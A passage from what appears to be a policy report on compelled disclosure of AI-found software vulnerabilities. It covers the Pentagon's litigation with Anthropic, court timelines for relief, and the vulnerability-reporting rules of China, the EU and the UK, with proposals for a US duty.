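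Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News report. The Clearinghouse's summary gets her position backwards.

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, so both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, objecting that the majority had excused missing procedures on the ground that they wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November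 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin gave too little weight to its need for a dependable supplier. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she discounted the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but it doesn't explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business.

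A developer that declined to give findings to Gold Eagle could face similar pressure. Lin treated both Anthropic's private and public explanations of its limits as protected speech, so a developer that refuses should put its reasons in writing. It might still struggle to prove retaliation if officials cut its contracts without announcing their motives on social media.

### How long relief takes

The table compares the designation with earlier cases by the number of days from the start of each government action to the ruling that stopped it.

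| Government action | Started | Stopped | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against a talk on subway-card flaws | 9 August 2008 | 19 August 2008 | 10 |
| Ban on publishing the Pentagon Papers | 15 June 1971 | 30 June 1971 | 15 |
| Trump's and Hegseth's orders against Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 |
| Truman's steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 |
| Trump's emergency tariffs | 4 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 381 |
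| Pentagon's section 4713 designation of Anthropic | 4 March 2026 | Still in force | None |

The two quickest cases concerned speech, and in both the government needed a judge's order to silence anyone, so courts were involved from the start. Truman's steel seizure and Trump's tariffs took effect without a court's approval, and the companies had to sue while the orders were in force. A judge refused to halt the steel seizure the day after it began. Another judge ruled for the companies on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided. Importers paid well over $100 billion in tariffs before they won.

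### When the checks fail

A court can stop an order only if somebody sues. Usually only the developer knows about an order for its findings, and the developer may have little reason to challenge it. General Motors never challenged the order to make ventilators, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the export letter in June. Maintainers and users might lose more from an order than the developer does, but they would seldom learn of it in time to sue.

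Secrecy makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to challenge these powers in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and human rights groups could not challenge surveillance under section 702 because they couldn't prove that the government was collecting their messages. A maintainer who suspected that officials had silenced a developer would have the same problem. The developer could sue under seal, as recipients of national security letters have done.

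A threat may work even if the government never issues an order that a judge could review. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then didn't, so no court decided whether he could have. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. That ruling would help a developer whose regulator privately warned it not to report a flaw. It would less clearly help a developer that handed over records because it feared losing a contract.

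A challenger can win in court too late for the ruling to help. In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe flaws in Boston's subway cards at a Sunday session of a hacker conference. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, and a judge barred it the next day. Another judge lifted the ban ten days later, after the conference had ended. The ban didn't keep the flaws secret, because the conference had already distributed the slides and the authority had filed the students' confidential report in the public court record.

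Courts can repair some of the damage from a forced handover. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that judges could still order the government to return or destroy tapes it had already obtained. A similar order could require an agency to delete its copy of a vulnerability finding. It couldn't erase what the staff had learned or undo a spying operation that had already used the flaw.

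### An order that arrives on a Friday

At 4:30 p.m. on a Friday, an official emails the developer an order to deliver its 60 findings of vulnerabilities in open-source software by 9 a.m. on Monday and tell nobody outside the company about them. He cites the Defense Production Act and the president's constitutional powers. The developer decides to challenge the order in court.

| When | What the developer can do | Where it probably stands |
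|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | Ask for the written reasons and more time, and list the maintainers it has already warned | Officials may not have written any reasons yet |
| Saturday and Sunday | Sue, and ask the judge on duty for a temporary restraining order | A judge can rule the same day |
| Monday | Argue for the order at a short hearing | The judge may block the handover but leave the ban on disclosure in place |
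| Weeks 2 to 4 | Seek a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the final ruling | Lin took 17 days from the lawsuit |
| Week 6 | Defend its win, or appeal | A higher court may have suspended the injunction |
| Months 6 to 7 | Win or lose the main case | Lin took six months and the D.C. Circuit almost seven |
| Month 9 and later | Ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to step in | Anthropic was still waiting at this stage |

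Monday matters most. A judge with little time will usually try to preserve the existing situation until both sides can present evidence. Blocking the handover does that, because a handover can't be reversed. But the judge may also see a warning to 60 maintainers as irreversible and tell the developer to wait. The developer should ask separately for permission to warn them, and explain that their users are exposed in the meantime. A ban on warnings that lasted until a preliminary injunction ruling could run nearly as long as Anthropic's new 30-day patching deadline, and the maintainers wouldn't yet know about the flaws.

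The developer might consider warning the maintainers over the weekend despite the official's order. If prosecutors charged it with disobeying the official, it could usually argue in its defence that the order was unlawful. It couldn't safely warn them after Monday if the judge had told it to wait, because the Supreme Court held in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) that people must obey a court order until a court lifts it, even if the order may be unconstitutional.

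The developer's options would be different under other kinds of order. If it received a subpoena under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, it could refuse on Monday and wait for the government to go to court, though it would risk prosecution if its objections were weak. An is-informed letter from the Commerce Department would bind it at once, and Congress has barred the usual kind of lawsuit against such letters. If agents had a search warrant, a judge would already have approved the search, and they could leave with a copy of the disk on Friday night. The developer's lawyers could then only ask for the copy back or for limits on its use.

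## What do China, the European Union and the United Kingdom require?

Companies that sell software in China must report flaws in their own products to the government within two days, even if nobody has exploited them. The European Union requires companies to report a flaw only if attackers are already using it. The United Kingdom has no general duty to report flaws, but ministers can serve secret notices on technology companies, and one kind might cover an AI developer's findings.

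China, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote these rules before AI models could find software flaws in large numbers, so the rules mostly concern product makers and communications companies, not outsiders who find flaws in other people's code.

| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Makers of hardware and software | Makers of hardware and software | A telecommunications operator that receives a notice |
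| What they must provide | Any flaw in their own products | Flaws in their own products that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Whatever the notice specifies |
| To whom | The industry ministry | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The government, including its intelligence agencies |
| How soon | Two days | 24 hours for a first warning | The notice sets the date |
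| What officials may do with it | Share it with the police ministry and the national response centre | Pass it to other member states, or delay doing so | Use it for investigations or national security |

### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued its vulnerability rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that a maker that learns of a flaw in its product must check it, start fixing it and report it on the industry ministry's platform within two days. The ministry will therefore often know about a flaw before a patch exists. A maker that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). Legislators amended the parent statute, the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic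 of China* (National People's Congress, 2025), in October 2025, so those amounts may be out of date.

The text only encourages people who find flaws in other companies' products to tell the ministry, but officials may expect more. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the tool. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, took this as a sign that finders have to report flaws in other companies' code too. Alibaba may also have had to report the flaw as a network operator, since *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Fangda, says the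 two-day deadline also applies to network operators. Either way, a Chinese AI developer would be taking a risk if it treated reporting as optional.

The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. For a flaw to be published earlier, they must assess it jointly with the maker and let the two ministries publish it. Researchers may not release tools made for attacks, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish any information about flaws. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, but the ban covers only doing so illegally.

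Researchers also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can report a Windows flaw to Microsoft but can't give the details to the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh if Microsoft doesn't answer.

These rules can affect flaws found by an American developer. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the rules apply to companies that do business in China. Suppose the developer in the example of 100 findings warns an American router maker about one of the 20 flaws in commercial products. If the maker sells the router in China, it would have to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, despite the embargo. American officials might still not know about it, because reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary.

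### Do Chinese state hackers use the reports?

The best evidence that they could is the route a report takes after a company files it. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry must share reports with the police ministry and with the national response centre, CNCERT/CC. The centre runs a database whose partners receive advance details of flaws. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a Chinese military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

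In its 2022 report on digital threats, Microsoft said that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, probably because of the new rules. But the rules had been in force for less than a year, and the hackers may have had other new sources of zero-days.

China's intelligence ministry had another source of software flaws besides the reports that companies must file within two days. It runs a separate database with 151 partner companies, which have to supply flaws as a condition of membership. Cary and Del Rosso added up the membership requirements and calculated that the partners must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They did not count what the companies actually sent. Chinese hackers could therefore have become better supplied with flaws without receiving any of the two-day reports.

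Several claims about the reporting rules concern these other channels. In 2017, four years before the rules, the security company Recorded Future found that the intelligence ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws in its database so that hackers could use them. Leaked chats from the Chinese contractor i-Soon, as described in Insurance Journal (2025), suggest that flaws from a hacking contest reached the police ministry. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, is more categorical in its annual report, *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). It asserts that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government and that researchers must submit everything they find. The second claim goes further than the text of the 2021 rules.

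*China* (2024), by the French security company Intrinsec, has similar problems. Intrinsec says the two-day reports go to the intelligence ministry's database, but the Chinese lawyers and the Atlantic Council study agree that they go to the industry ministry. Intrinsec submitted a made-up flaw to the intelligence ministry's database and found that the form encouraged submitters to include attack code and promised larger rewards for fuller reports. That is good evidence of what the ministry wants from volunteers. Intrinsec also found that the database took more than 13 days to list a critical flaw in Fortinet security products and then backdated the entry. It suspected that officials had delayed the listing to help hackers, but Fortinet had already announced the flaw, so the delay would have hidden little.

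Some evidence suggests that the system collects flaws without getting them fixed. The response centre published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. A foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to the industry ministry but did not hear about flaws that others had found in them. Bureaucracy could explain part of this, because the centre can't publish a flaw until a patch exists, and companies already reporting to the ministry have less reason to send the centre voluntary reports too.

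Some two-day reports plausibly reach state hackers, but neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a particular report to an attack. They couldn't look inside the ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. They also accept that the platform may help defenders, if security companies can use the reports to detect attacks before a patch is ready. Intrinsec suspects that the largest foreign companies avoid the duty by fixing flaws quietly or filing incomplete reports, but it gives no examples.

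### The EU's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required anyone who sells hardware or software in the EU to report flaws that attackers are using. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that the company must tell affected users. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, and the act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

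This duty covers actively exploited flaws in a company's own products, so it mostly doesn't apply to an AI developer that finds flaws in other people's software (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it without the system owner's permission, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Flaws found in good-faith research generally don't count. Even if the developer in the example sold every product affected by its 100 findings, it would have nothing to report until an attacker exploited one of the flaws.

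The developer does have to report attacks on its own products, such as a desktop app or a coding tool that customers install. If it gives a browser maker convincing evidence that criminals are using a flaw in the browser, the browser maker has 24 hours to report it. From 11 December 2027, the act will also require makers to tell the maintainer when they find a flaw in a component they use, including an open-source one. That duty is closer to what AI developers do, but it covers only code in the company's own products, and the report goes to the maintainer, not a government.

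The reporting duty applies to products already on the market, even ones the maker no longer supports. But makers don't have to search old products for vulnerabilities, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance.

While legislators were debating the act in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the reports would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or an agency could use for its own hacking. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or offensive operations.

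The final act limits the first danger better than the second. A report goes simultaneously to one national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards it to teams in the other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases the first team can delay forwarding it on security grounds, as the European Commission explains, and a maker can mark a report so that ENISA at first sees only part of it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ENISA accepts responsibility for protecting what companies submit. The early reports also contain much less than a Chinese volunteer's attack code. In *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), ENISA asks for general information and an initial assessment within 72 hours. Stolen reports could still show other attackers which products to examine. But at least one attacker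 already knows of each reported flaw, so the reports are a less valuable target than a store of unused zero-days.

Reporting has begun with a basic web form. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the platform went live on the day the duty began, in English only and without any way to file automatically. A company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026) notes that the right team depends on where the company mainly makes decisions about product security, and that officials have published no list of factors for determining that location. The platform doesn't yet take voluntary reports, so an AI developer that wanted to send findings to European authorities would have to contact a national team directly. Organisations that support open-source projects come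 under the duty in December 2027.

### Britain's secret notices

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give two main kinds of notice to a telecommunications operator. A technical capability notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants, for instance by removing encryption that it applied itself. A national security notice can require any steps that a minister considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. A senior judge must approve each notice. The recipient may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission, and unlike an American gag order, the ban has no set timetable for review.

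The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to create a way into encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. The order threatened Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps even Apple from reading a customer's stored files. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users later that month. It also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal ruled in April that the basic details could be public.

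American officials objected that the order could expose Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. According to the Financial Times, the Home Office issued a new notice the following month that covered only British users. When the newspaper reported this in October, Apple was still not offering the setting to new users in Britain. Neither side may freely confirm the second notice, so whether it remains in force is uncertain.

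A technical capability notice could probably help the government obtain some findings. The act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to include services that help people create or store communications, which would probably cover an AI chat service with British customers. A notice could require the developer to keep customers' sessions in a form it can hand over, and the government could then use a warrant to obtain one of the 15 sessions in the example. The notice wouldn't require the developer to hand over its own research, because its purpose is to prepare the company for warrants about other people's communications.

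A national security notice is a more likely route to the 60 open-source findings. The law's wording is broad enough for an intelligence agency to make a serious argument that a developer's backlog would help it work more effectively. However, the notice can go only to an operator in the UK, so a developer that keeps its findings in California could argue that its London office doesn't hold them. Ministers also can't use a notice in place of a warrant. No publicly known notice has demanded vulnerability findings. If a notice did, the secrecy rule would stop the developer from mentioning it, but the developer could probably still warn maintainers about flaws it had found itself.

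An agency that received the findings wouldn't have to publish them or fix the flaws. GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether to tell a maker about a vulnerability through a process much like the American equities process. Officials start from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, but they can decide otherwise.

### What a US reporting duty could copy

If an American law required reports only of flaws known to be under attack, as EU law does, it would collect almost nothing from AI developers, because few of the flaws their models find meet that test. If it instead applied China's reporting deadline to anyone who finds a flaw, it would collect nearly all of them. Anthropic would have had to report its whole backlog of confirmed flaws, and the government would hold a large store of unpatched ones.

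Cary and Del Rosso advised against copying China even in part. They concluded that it would achieve nothing to make companies that report a flaw to Beijing tell CISA as well. They argued that the US government doesn't defend private networks, and that in 2018 and 2019 software makers were patching flaws about nine days after a report. They also thought that a central database of flaws and attacks would attract foreign spies. Open-source software is no longer patched within about nine days, and most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in it remain unpatched. CISA also protects federal civilian networks, so it would benefit from knowing which unpatched flaws a Chinese ministry has heard about. But slower patching strengthens the warning about spies, because each stolen report would stay useful for longer.

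A more careful duty could borrow the EU's practice of asking for general information first. Within a few days of confirming a serious flaw, a developer would name the product, rate the severity and say whether it had told the maker. It would hand over the steps for reproducing the flaw only if attackers began using it or the maker failed to respond. Officials could set priorities from a list of the 60 open-source findings without holding instructions for reproducing all of them. Customers would remain responsible for the 15 flaws in their own code, so the developer wouldn't have to read their sessions to find flaws to report.

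Limits on how agencies may use the reports would matter as much as the deadline. China's Cybersecurity Law has long limited officials to using the information they collect for network security, yet foreigners still suspect that intelligence agencies get the reports, because nobody outside the government can check. Foreigners would also doubt an American ban on intelligence use unless an inspector general could audit compliance and publish how many flaws agencies had withheld. Congress could also require developers to warn the software's maker no later than the government, so that an agency would never be the only one to know. European and Asian makers would then have less reason to view American reports with the suspicion that American companies have toward Chinese ones.
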